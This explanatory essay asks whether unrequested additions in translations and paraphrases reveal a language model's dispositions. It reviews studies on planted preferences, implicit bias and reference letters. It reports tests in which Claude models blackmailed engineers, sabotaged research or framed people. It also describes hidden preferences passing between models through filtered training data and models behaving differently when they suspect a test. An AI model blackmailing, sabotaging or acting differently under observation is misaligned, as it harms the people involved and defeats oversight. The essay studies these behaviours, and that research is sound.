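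On the simplest account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C held. On this account, a glass is fragile because it would break if somebody struck it, even if nobody ever does. Similarly, a model is disposed to add warnings to translations of violent court rulings if it would add one when asked to translate such a ruling, even if nobody ever asks.

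On this account, even a very narrow habit is a disposition. Whisper, for example, is disposed to write stock phrases from subtitles when a recording contains no speech. People who call a model prejudiced or preachy mean a disposition that shows up in a wider range of conditions. Fragility is also wide in this sense, since a fragile vase may break when someone strikes, twists or shakes it. It is therefore useful to find out how wide a range of conditions would produce an insertion.

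### Masks and mimics

A glass wrapped in packing material is a problem for the simple account. The glass wouldn't break if struck, yet it seems as fragile as it was before it was wrapped. Philosophers say the packing *masks* the disposition, meaning that the disposition is present but something stops it from showing.

Briakou and colleagues found that an instruction such as "output the translation and nothing else" suppresses added commentary quite well. But the instruction doesn't change anything the model learned in training. A model that translates a violent ruling without comment under this instruction may still comment when a user leaves it out.

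The philosopher David Lewis preferred to make the condition more specific, so that the glass is disposed to break when struck without packing around it. Researchers can do the same by including the instruction when they state a result. Gemma 4 often added warnings to court passages when the prompt just asked for a translation, and that would still be true if it added none under a stricter instruction.

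The opposite problem is a *mimic*, which produces the behaviour without the disposition. Lewis imagined someone who hates Styrofoam and tears up a Styrofoam dish when they hear it being struck. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, Gemma 2 sometimes added swear words to translations when Nishimwe and colleagues gave it guidelines about profanity. Someone who saw only the translations might conclude that Gemma tends to swear, but the guidelines were probably the cause.

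Lewis replied that breaking shows fragility only if it happens through a direct and standard process. We rarely know what process led a model to add something, so we have to infer it from when the model makes the addition and when it doesn't.

Models also behave differently from one attempt to the next, so we can't simply say what a model "would" do. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that a thing has a disposition if it would show the behaviour in a suitable proportion of the cases where the condition holds. This suits language models and lets us say that one model is more disposed to add warnings than another. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is hard to say what a proportion of all possible cases means or how much weight each case should get. In the Swiss study of court rulings, for example, the rate of warnings depended heavily on how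 severe the chosen passages were.

### Associations, habits and tendencies

If a model paraphrases "Dad smoked on the balcony every evening" as "Sadly, Dad smoked on the balcony every evening," several things could explain the added "sadly."

The model may have learned an association. If much of what people write about fathers who smoke is about illness, a regretful word is likely in such a sentence. A base model trained on the same text should then add the word too, and it might not appear in a sentence about a teenager smoking outside a club.

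The word could also come from a trained habit tied to one kind of task. Perhaps raters in post-training preferred edits that showed concern for health. The model would then add such remarks when paraphrasing or editing, but not when writing a packing list for a trip with Dad.

If the model has a tendency that holds across tasks, it might add unrequested nicotine patches to a packing list or mention giving up smoking in a birthday poem for Dad.

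These explanations aren't sharply separate, because a model with the same habit in enough different tasks would be hard to distinguish from one with a general tendency. Even a general tendency is only a pattern of behaviour, so it wouldn't show that the model has an opinion about smoking.

### Rival explanations of an insertion

Before we treat an insertion as a sign of a general tendency, we need to consider what else could have produced it. Most of the examples in the table come from studies described earlier.

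| Explanation | Example | Observation that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | A nurse of unknown sex becomes *el enfermero* | The choice disappears in a language that doesn't require it, and the rate is similar for nurses and mechanics |
| Misreading of the source | "Chanted" becomes "changed" | The error becomes rarer when the source is clearer, and similar errors appear on neutral subjects |
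| Training-data residue | A subtitle credit appears over silence | The wording matches a known kind of document, and a model trained without those documents doesn't produce it |
| A product rule | A translated court ruling carries a warning | The warning appears on topics the rule covers, but not on bad behaviour outside it |
| Wording of the prompt | "Decision" becomes "decryption" in a prompt about ciphers | The insertion changes when the instruction changes and the source stays the same |
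| Judge's error | A judge counts an ordinary omission as softening | Other judges don't find it, or the same judge also flags texts that nobody changed |

The same insertion can have more than one explanation. Grammar may force a translator to choose a gender, while a learned association determines which one. A product rule may also create a trained habit if the developer trains the model to follow it instead of enforcing it with a separate filter.

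### Plain incompetence

A model may change a text simply because it is bad at the task. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much damage this does in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and wrote five to ten editing tasks for each, every one paired with a second task that reversed it. In one pair, the model split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one file in date order.

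A perfect editor would end up with the original document, so nobody had to write a model answer for each task. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that compared the content of the two versions. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms did not affect the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowered the score considerably.

They tested 19 models on ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits. The table gives the average score for four of the models, where 100 means the content survived intact. It also gives the share of runs with at least one serious failure, meaning a round trip that lowered the score by 10 points or more.

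| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

Serious failures accounted for more than 80% of the damage for every model. Many round trips were nearly perfect, and a few went badly wrong. The weakest models mostly deleted content, while the strongest more often left an item in place but got it wrong, which is harder for a user to notice.

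The scores after two edits are the better comparison for a single paraphrase or translation. At that point, the three strongest models had lost or got wrong about 5% of the content on average. These edits were harder than most paraphrasing, and the companies have since released newer models. Scores in the GPT family rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months, so the figures may already overstate the errors.

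Splitting up a set of accounts leaves little room for prejudice, so these errors suggest how much a model may alter through incompetence alone. If a model changes the meaning of 3% of one party's speeches, we need to know how often it does the same to another party's speeches, or to gardening advice. Laban and colleagues counted errors but didn't check whether they leaned in any direction, so their results can't show whether incompetence alone would produce a slant.

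Incompetence can sometimes produce errors in a consistent direction, since mistakes such as "own" for "owl" lean toward likelier wording. The length of the text may help distinguish incompetence from a disposition, because incompetence should matter more in long documents. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 edits to documents of about 1,000 tokens, but 59.9 when the documents were ten times as long. If a model slants short, clear sentences as often as long reports, incompetence is a less likely explanation.

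The same study also gives reason for caution about automated judges. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 to rate how well the content of two versions matched, and compared its ratings with the scores from their programs. The correlation was 0.63 overall, but only 0.47 when the two versions were similar in length and missing text didn't make the mismatch obvious. Insertions of a word or two belong in this second group because they barely change the length.

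### A preference planted on purpose

In most studies of insertions, nobody knows in advance what the model is disposed to do, so the findings can't be checked against a known disposition. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, gave a model a preference and then looked for signs of it. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a standing instruction that it loved a particular animal, thought about it all the time and should "imbue" its answers with that love. They then told it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences faithfully, to be "a lens, not a filter", and to output nothing else.

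These sentences had nothing to do with animals. One was about how microscopes magnify small objects. Another model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less. They also discarded paraphrases with words connected to the animal, which for dolphins included "sea", "swim" and "fin".

They used 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases to train a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano. For comparison, they trained another copy on paraphrases by a neutral model, which had no standing instruction. They then asked each copy 50 questions about its favourite animal, repeating each question 200 times.

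The copy trained on the dolphin-lover's paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison copy. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 3 points for elephants and wolves. For owls it was 3.6 points, which could have been chance.

The effect also appeared when the sentences insulted the animal, for example by calling dolphins "vicious bullies". With these sentences, the difference was 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Training on many sentences about dolphins can't explain this, because the copy trained on the neutral model's paraphrases of the same insults chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, close to the 31.8% for a model with no extra training.

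The planted preference must have left some trace in the choice of words, but the researchers don't know what it was. A person may not be able to recognise it as being about dolphins. Such traces may also affect only copies of the same model, since the evidence that they affect different models is mixed.

We can't tell from the experiment how often the model added its love of dolphins to a paraphrase, because the filters were designed to remove visible insertions. But the appendix gives the share of paraphrases that passed the fidelity check, and the share that failed is a clue to how often the model did this.

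| Sentences | Rejected, animal-loving model | Rejected, neutral model |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to animals (dolphin test) | 15.2% | 12.8% |
| Insulting dolphins | 45.7% | 40.9% |
| Unrelated to animals (eagle test) | 16.3% | 13.7% |
| Insulting eagles | 61.1% | 58.2% |

The animal-loving model failed more often in all four comparisons, by 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points. Each figure is based on about 4,000 paraphrases, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. The planted preference seems to have made the paraphrases slightly less faithful, even under a very strict instruction.

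But the judge also rejected gibberish, awkward phrasing and incomplete sentences, so a rejected paraphrase didn't necessarily mention the animal. Two conflicting instructions might make a model write more clumsily whatever they were about. Researchers could test this by giving another model a standing instruction of the same length about something dull, such as office opening hours. They could also read the rejected paraphrases and count how many mention dolphins.

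Some paraphrases that passed the first check but failed a second show how easy it is to mistake an error for a preference. Asked to paraphrase a claim that ecosystems would benefit from "reallocating dolphin budgets", the dolphin-loving model wrote that they would benefit from "redirecting funds towards dolphins", which looks like advocacy. But it also misread "makes dolphins sicken me" as saying that dolphins become ill, which does not favour them. Gisler and colleagues counted both as softened or reversed sentiment, although both could be misreadings of awkward sentences.

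The neutral model made similar changes. It softened a claim that dolphins were a "terrible model organism" by calling them "unsuitable". In another case it introduced itself as "a lens that faithfully paraphrases content", a phrase it clearly took from the prompt.

Someone who read only the paraphrases that passed the filters would probably have concluded that the model had no preference for dolphins. An output with nothing added is good evidence that a model can do this task faithfully under this instruction, which may be all the user needs to know. It is much weaker evidence that the model lacks preferences that would show elsewhere.

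This result is limited because the first model's preference came from an instruction, not from training. The request for a faithful paraphrase may have overridden that instruction. The trained copies would make a better test, since they chose dolphins without the standing instruction. Researchers could ask them to paraphrase stories about the sea, then count the insertions before filtering anything.

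### Whether trained behaviour carries over

Developers also want to know whether a behaviour learned in one situation will appear in another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional tests in which a model could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

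The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also gave good ethical reasons for the assistant's choices, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples.

A much smaller set of examples worked about as well. In these, the user rather than the assistant faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave advice. Training on them also produced better results in a broader automated audit than training on scenarios like the test. The researchers warn that training on such scenarios can hide a problem without doing much to fix it elsewhere.

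Two models can therefore behave equally well on one test and differently outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like these and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Similarly, if a developer trained a model on court rulings to stop it adding warnings, we could infer little from a clean score on new rulings about how it would handle a victim's letter or a crime novel.

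Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when safety training doesn't cover a situation well. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. If the same is true of translation, models should show more habits from pretraining in languages and text types that post-training covers poorly, but the study didn't test this.

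Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If that is right, we shouldn't assume, without checking, that a paraphrasing habit created by post-training will appear in other tasks.

Some training does carry over, however. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that a change can spread from one test of deception to another, but weaker evidence that changing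 one kind of behaviour will affect an unrelated kind.

### Designing a better test

Suppose we suspect, as in the invented example, that a model tends to add disapproval when a text mentions smoking. We could test this with pairs of passages that differ in one feature, such as "Dad smoked on the balcony every evening" and "Dad read on the balcony every evening". If the model adds "sadly" equally often to both, smoking isn't what prompts the word. The pairs also help to rule out incompetence, because the two sentences are about equally easy to paraphrase.

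People should paraphrase the same passages for comparison, since some of them may also add a regretful word. If the developer has released the base version of the model, it should paraphrase them too. It would need a few sample paraphrases to continue from, and the post-trained version should receive the same samples. If both versions add such words equally often, post-training probably isn't the cause.

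Researchers should test each passage with several instructions, from "Paraphrase this" to "Paraphrase this and add nothing". If a model adds remarks under the first instruction but not the second, this suggests a tendency to add them that the strict instruction suppresses. If it adds them only under one unusual phrasing, that phrasing is the more likely cause.

The judges shouldn't know whether a person, the base model or the assistant wrote each paraphrase. They will see which passages mention smoking, so we should ask them only to mark words in the paraphrase that have no counterpart in the source. A second group could judge from the marked words alone whether they express disapproval. This would avoid some of the disagreement over tone and moralising in the Swiss study. We could also plant some insertions ourselves to see how many the judges miss.

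The model should then do an unrelated task, such as planning a weekend timetable, once for someone who smokes and once for someone who reads. Unrequested advice to give up smoking would suggest that the behaviour isn't limited to paraphrasing. We would need to try several such tasks before calling it a general tendency.

Common insertions don't require a large experiment. About 70 outputs per condition are usually enough to distinguish a rate of 26.5% from one of 8.2%, the rates at which Gemma 4 added warnings to translations and summaries. Rare insertions need far more. Suppose the true rates of disapproval are 0.5% for the reading passages and 1% for the smoking ones. The *Two Proportions Sample Size Calculator* uses a standard formula from a 1981 textbook by the statistician Joseph Fleiss. With equal groups, the number of outputs needed in each is

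n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.005 and 0.01, the formula gives about 4,700 outputs per condition. We would expect about 23 insertions for the reading passages and 47 for the smoking passages.

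The formula assumes that the outputs are independent, but ten paraphrases of the same sentence tend to resemble one another. If their correlation were 0.2, we would need 2.8 times as many outputs, or about 13,000 per condition. Writing more passages is therefore better than reusing the same ones.

A small test with no insertions can also be misleading. Even if none of 300 independent outputs contains one, the true rate could be as high as 1%. At that rate, a service that produces a million translations a day would insert something into 10,000 of them.

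## Do these tasks reveal more than open-ended prompts?

Researchers can study whether a model moralises, flatters or takes sides by asking it for advice, an opinion or a story, as well as by looking at what it adds to a translation or paraphrase. Anyone can check those additions against the source, but that doesn't mean translation and paraphrase bring out more of what a model tends to do. In the closest thing to a direct comparison, the models moved further from the original text when the task gave them more freedom.

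### What would make one probe better

A probe is any task researchers use to look for a tendency in a model. One probe can be better than another in four ways. It may show the tendency more often in models that have it, or give fewer false alarms with models that don't. The model may be less likely to treat it as a test. Its results may better predict how the model behaves with ordinary users.

The first two advantages don't always go together. Suppose 100 models tend to flatter people and another 100 don't. We ask each model to give feedback on an essay, then to paraphrase one.

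| Probe | Flattering models that add praise | Other models that add praise |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 60 | 30 |
| Paraphrase | 10 | 1 |

Asking for feedback on the essay identifies 60 of the flattering models, while asking for a paraphrase identifies 10. But 30 of the other models also praise the essay when asked for feedback, perhaps because it is good, so a model that praises it has a 67% chance (60 in 90) of being a flatterer. Only one of the other models adds praise to a paraphrase, so a model that does this has a 91% chance (10 in 11) of being a flatterer.

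When no praise appears, a request for feedback is more informative than a request for a paraphrase. A model that gives no praise in its feedback has a 36% chance (40 in 110) of being a flatterer, down from the 50% we started with. After a paraphrase without praise, the chance is still 48% (90 in 189). With numbers like these, praise added to a paraphrase would be strong evidence that the model is a flatterer, but its absence would barely change the odds.

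### Fifty rounds of rewriting

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) compared one constrained task with two freer ones. It used 20 texts written by people: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. A model received each text with an instruction to rephrase it without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. A fresh copy of the model then received the output with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. The researchers ran five chains for every combination of text, instruction and model. The six models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, are now old.

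Only "rephrase" is a faithful-transformation task. Programs scored every text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property, the researchers then fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of a chain from the value at the start:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

If the slope *s* is 0, every chain ends at the same predicted value, whatever text it began with. If *s* is 1 and the intercept *I* is 0, the texts keep their initial values. When *s* is between 0 and 1, a chain leaves one value unchanged, which the researchers call an *attractor*. Setting the final value equal to the initial value gives the attractor as *I*/(1 − *s*). Its strength is 1 − |*s*|.

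Suppose that positivity is scored from −1 to +1, and its line has *I* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.8. The attractor is at 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and its strength is 0.2. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 ends its chain at −0.3, and a second chain of 50 steps takes it to −0.14. Each chain removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5. If the steps were equally strong, the first paraphrase would move the text by less than 0.005, too little to notice in a single output.

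"Continue" produced the strongest attractors, followed by "take inspiration" and then "rephrase". The estimated difference in strength between "continue" and "rephrase" was 0.22 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two freer tasks also had more positive attractors. Under "rephrase", the spread of positivity among the texts looked much the same after 50 steps as at the start.

These instructions differ in more than how much freedom they allow, so Perez and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B for new versions of the texts with "very minor", "a few small", "moderate", "notable" or "radical" changes. Except for length, the attractors became stronger as the prompt allowed larger changes.

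Unlike the other properties, toxicity fell quickly to almost zero, even under "rephrase", which fits the evidence that models soften harsh wording when they paraphrase. This result may depend on very few texts, though. The researchers chose the five social media comments to cover the range of toxicity, and the abstracts and news articles presumably contained little to begin with. In a comparison of base and post-trained versions of two models, post-training seemed to move toxicity more strongly toward its final level but hardly changed that level, so the base models may already have drifted toward inoffensive text.

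### What the chains count against

Rephrasing mostly restrained the models' habits in these chains, whereas we would expect it to bring them out most clearly if constrained tasks revealed more about a model. Similarly, in the student essays that Abdulhai and colleagues studied, grammar edits changed the text far less than broader instructions did.

But a strong attractor doesn't necessarily reflect a strong preference. The slope measures how much of the starting text's character survives, and the "continue" task discards that text almost at once. Each model outputs only its own continuation, so the third model in the chain never sees the original. A model that wrote about random subjects in random moods would also have a slope near 0, and so a strength near 1. Every combination of model, task and property in the study had an attractor by this definition, so we learn little from finding one.

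The position of a weak attractor is also hard to estimate. If *s* is 0.95, an *I* of 0.01 puts the attractor at 0.2, while an *I* of 0.02 puts it at 0.4. Small errors like this could account for some of the difference in positivity between "rephrase" and the freer tasks.

Having the source text lets researchers identify what a model changed. In one published example, the source is an angry social media comment that calls somebody "no friend of mine" and an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 rounds of "rephrase", GPT-3.5's version still ends the friendship and complains of arrogance, but it drops "ignorant" and "blow-hard" and adds that the person lacks empathy. Researchers can then check whether the model makes similar changes to other insults.

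After 50 rounds of "take inspiration", the comment had become a short essay on empathy and "authentic connections". After 50 rounds of "continue", it had become a tribute to a dead friend. These texts are much further from the original, and they suggest that GPT-3.5 drifts toward sentimental writing. But nothing in the tribute counts as an unrequested addition, because the instruction allowed any new text. We would also need to know what people write after 50 rounds of the same task before calling the tribute unusually sentimental.

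Knowing the source text therefore makes a small shift easier to interpret, but the shift may still be a plain error. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item opened with a lorry driver being fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After 100 trips through Thai with Llama 3.1 8B, the story had become one in which a large rock hit a small car and caused an explosion, and the car received $50,000 in compensation.

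The explosion is a free addition, but it is weak evidence that Llama tends to add explosions. On the news texts, Llama's factual accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French, which suggests that much of the loss came from poor translation. Changes would have to share a direction to suggest a tendency, but the researchers measured only how far the texts moved from the original. They also found that more restrictive prompts reduced the drift, which agrees with the results for "rephrase".

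### When freedom hides a tendency

Open-ended prompts also make it easier for a model to leave a subject out. In the study of ambiguous photographs of people at work, the models defaulted to male when they had to guess a person's gender, but their free descriptions didn't show this default.

Translation into Spanish is more like the guess than the description, so a constrained task can reveal more than an open one when it forces a choice. A paraphrase usually doesn't force a choice of tone, because it can stay as cheerful or gloomy as its source.

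Warnings follow neither pattern. In the study of Swiss court rulings, Gemma 4 added them more often to translations than to summaries, while Apertus did the reverse. A model can put a warning before any text, however strictly the task limits changes to the text itself, so the freedom a task allows in rewriting may have little effect on how often models add warnings.

### Reference letters with and without a biography

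An older study, *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023), examined reference letters written with and without a source. For the letters without a source, the researchers gave ChatGPT little more than a name, gender, age and occupation, and collected 120 letters. The odds of "agentic" words, which present someone as a confident leader, were 1.18 times as high in letters for men as in letters for women. For "communal" words, which present someone as warm and helpful, the odds were 0.91 times as high.

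In the second part, ChatGPT and an early open model called Alpaca wrote about 10,000 letters from biographies. Each biography had a male and a female version with the same career. A classifier found a higher share of agentic sentences in the letters for men. For ChatGPT the p-value was about 10⁻²⁵, but with 6,000 letters even a modest difference can produce a very small p-value. If half of the letters were for women, the published test statistic implies a difference of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

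The bias therefore persisted when the model had a biography to work from. We can't tell whether the biography reduced it, because the researchers counted words in the first part and sentences in the second.

Wan and colleagues also separately analyzed sentences that the biography didn't support, which is close to looking for insertions. They used a program to classify each sentence of a letter by whether the full biography implied it. In ChatGPT's letters for women, the unsupported sentences were less agentic than the full letters, while in its letters for men they were more positive and formal. The researchers concluded that unsupported content amplifies gender bias.

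Their tests don't really support this conclusion. For men, they tested only whether the unsupported sentences scored higher than the full letters, and for women only whether they scored lower. For each of the three properties in both models, one gender has a tiny p-value and the other has a p-value of 0.99 or 1.00. In a one-sided test, a value that high means the difference went in the opposite direction from the one tested. ChatGPT's unsupported sentences were apparently less agentic than the full letters for men as well as women, and more positive for women as well as men.

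We would expect this if unsupported sentences simply differ from biographical ones. "A joy to work with" is warmer than a list of jobs, whether it describes a man or a woman. To test for amplification, the researchers could have compared the unsupported sentences about men with those about women.

A reference letter isn't meant to be a faithful transformation of a biography. Someone who asks for a recommendation wants praise, so a compliment that goes beyond the biography isn't an insertion. Surprisingly, though, the compliments differ between two people with the same career. Comparing letters written from paired biographies shows this without anyone having to decide which sentences the source allows, so open-ended tasks can also have a useful baseline.

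*Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (Mao, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) later used the same kind of pairing with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.0. Its 30 pairs of prompts were about applicants for training in orthopaedic surgery, and the prompts in each pair differed only in the name, Hannah or Eric, and the pronouns. Hannah's and Eric's letters had similar shares of agentic words (2.11% and 2.15%) and communal words (0.86% and 0.88%).

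The letters for Hannah did contain more personal pronouns, auxiliary verbs and words about communication. But the researchers compared 30 measures, so one or two differences should reach the usual 5% threshold by chance. None of the three differences reappeared when they repeated the experiment with the name Alex and changed only the pronouns. Instead, the letters for women contained more "prosocial" words, such as "loyal" and "dependable".

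ChatGPT may have become fairer since 2023, but this study was too small to establish that. It could detect differences of about half a standard deviation, and the earlier difference was probably half that size.

### Getting past trained caution

Developers train models to answer questions about values carefully. An indirect task such as translation doesn't look like one of these questions, so perhaps it can reveal associations that a direct question doesn't. The best-known evidence for this idea comes from word associations.

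Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024; final version 2025) found in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* that GPT-4 appeared unbiased on three existing benchmarks. They then gave GPT-4 and other models a task based on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words such as names and professions. In their task, the prompt lists words about careers and families in random order, and the model has to write a name, such as Ben or Julia, next to each one.

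The score is the share of career words that went to Ben plus the share of family words that went to Julia, minus 1. A model that always follows the stereotype scores 1, and one that always reverses it scores −1. If Ben gets three of seven career words and Julia five of seven family words, the score is 3/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.14. Bai and colleagues tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found significant bias in the expected direction for 15.

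Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". According to *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own word associations when prompted to reconsider them. Evidently it could recognise the stereotype but hadn't done so during the task.

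Some of the gap between direct and indirect tests may come from how researchers score them. In an indirect test from *Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model filled two blanks with names from a list, pairing one name with a good quality and the other with a bad one. In the direct version, the model rated its agreement with a similar statement that named the groups, and it could answer "neutral". The researchers found mild stereotypes in the direct test and strong ones in the indirect test. Post-training reduced the direct bias but barely changed the indirect bias.

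But the two scores have different baselines. If the list has five names from each group, a model that picked two different names at random would give the stereotyped answer about 28% of the time. A model that always chose "neutral" in the direct version would score 0. The word association test that Bai and colleagues used avoids this problem because random labels average 0.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated that test on newer models, with and without reasoning before the answer. They used the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias and ran each test 50 times.

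| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning removed about two thirds of the measured bias for the OpenAI and Claude models, and almost none for the other two. The OpenAI figures come from two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. For Claude, the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model.

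Apsel and Jones then replaced the names with neutral words that usually appear alongside positive or negative ones. People tend to "restore" peace and "cause" damage, for example. Reasoning didn't reduce these associations in any of the models, which suggests that it doesn't weaken every kind of association. Apsel and Jones think it may instead bring in values from training, while the model works out an answer or when it reviews one. They couldn't observe this directly.

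An indirect task may therefore bypass a model's trained caution only when the model does little reasoning before answering. The same could be true of translation. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the study of Basque occupations, and its masculine default might have been weaker if it had reasoned for longer, but the study didn't compare minimal reasoning with longer reasoning.

Word association isn't a faithful-transformation task, because the list of words has no meaning for the labels to preserve, and neither Ben nor Julia is the correct label for "kitchen". *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, covers word association, generated text and decisions, none of which requires a source either. The studies show that some indirect tasks reveal biases that direct questions miss, so translation plausibly does too, but they don't show that translation reveals more than other indirect tasks,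 such as the paired reference letters.

Psychologists have also argued for decades about what the human version measures. Apsel and Jones explain that many used to read it as a sign of hidden personal attitudes, but a newer view is that it mostly reflects which ideas a person has often encountered together. On that view, a language model's high score would be evidence of what it has learned to expect rather than of how it will treat anyone. Apsel and Jones say more work is needed to connect these scores with outcomes in real use.

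### Whether the model suspects a test

A model that detects a test may behave differently from how it would with a user. To check this, researchers would have to vary how realistic the situation looks and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, good behaviour in a test is a poor guide to how the model behaves when it doesn't detect one.

A model may be less likely to treat a request as a test when it is asked to translate something like a letter from a landlord. People often ask for translations of ordinary texts, and nothing in the request suggests an interest in the model's values.

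But many of the texts in published studies are ones that users are unlikely to send, such as an isolated sentence about a developer and a hairdresser, or a request for a recipe in "the aggressor's language". Sentences from well-known tests such as WinoMT may also appear in a model's training text, along with discussions of what the tests are for. Researchers who use such material can't assume that the model will treat it as an ordinary request.

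A model's suspicion that it is being tested would also affect the two kinds of probe differently. Asked about immigration, a suspicious model may give a guarded answer, which we might mistake for neutrality. When translating, it can do well by being faithful to the source, so suspicion would tend to make free additions rarer. Suspicion would have less effect on forced choices, since even a careful model has to make them unless it offers both versions.

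Researchers could measure the difference by asking a model with readable reasoning to translate a passage, give its opinion of it, or write a story on the same theme, then counting how often the reasoning mentions a test in each case. They should also include genuine requests from users who have agreed to share them, to see how often the model suspects a test when there isn't one. A low count wouldn't prove that the model suspected nothing, because it may not write down everything that affects its answer. Monitors designed to catch misbehaviour typically also rely partly on a model's written reasoning. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which describes the British government's tests of unreleased models, several properties that help these monitors are weakening.

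Suspicion is hardly a concern with dedicated systems. Nothing suggests that Whisper distinguishes a researcher's recording of silence from a silence in somebody's meeting.

### Better open-ended prompts

Many criticisms of open-ended probes are really about questionnaires, which aren't very open. The Political Compass Test, for example, asks people to agree or disagree with 62 statements and offers no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that models gave substantially different answers when they weren't forced to choose an option. The answers also changed with the method of forcing a choice, with small changes in wording, and when the models could reply in their own words.

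A single result from such a questionnaire is weak evidence of what a user will read. But translation, paraphrase and transcription tasks can be just as sensitive to wording. In the Swiss study, changing only the language of the instruction affected how often some models refused. The objection that questionnaire answers are unstable therefore also applies to a translation test with only one prompt.

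One response to the criticism is to use requests that people actually make, as Röttger and other colleagues did in *IssueBench* (2025). They combined about 3,900 templates from real conversations, such as a request to write a blog post, with 212 political issues in neutral, positive and negative wording, for a total of about 2.5 million prompts. Many of the slants they found persisted across different requests, which a single questionnaire can't show.

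A blog post still has no source to compare it with. If a model writes favourably about a carbon tax, the slant may reflect its training, the user's wording or the weight of the evidence. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by comparing similar requests, such as asking for one post in favour of the tax and another against it, then checking whether one contains more reservations. This resembles the comparison between Hannah's letters and Eric's, and it works best when we know that the two outputs should match.

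We sometimes don't know what a fair answer to an open-ended prompt would be. A post about vaccination and one about homeopathy shouldn't be equally favourable, so a difference between them isn't necessarily a bias. A translator doesn't have to decide which treatment works, and should carry over the praise or criticism in either text. So when people disagree about what a fair answer would be, a translation is easier to check than an essay.

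### Predicting ordinary use

No single probe best predicts how a model will behave in every use. A court that wants draft translations should test the model on court rulings, with the prompts its staff will use. Gemma's rate of added warnings is much more relevant to that court than a political questionnaire. For someone who wants advice about a divorce, a faithful translation of a lawyer's letter is weak evidence about the advice the model will give.

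Some tendencies also cannot show up in a translation. A model that gives in too easily when a user disagrees, or that steers every story toward a happy ending, could still translate perfectly. In the planted-preference experiment, a question about favourite animals would probably have immediately revealed the preference that was hidden in the filtered paraphrases.

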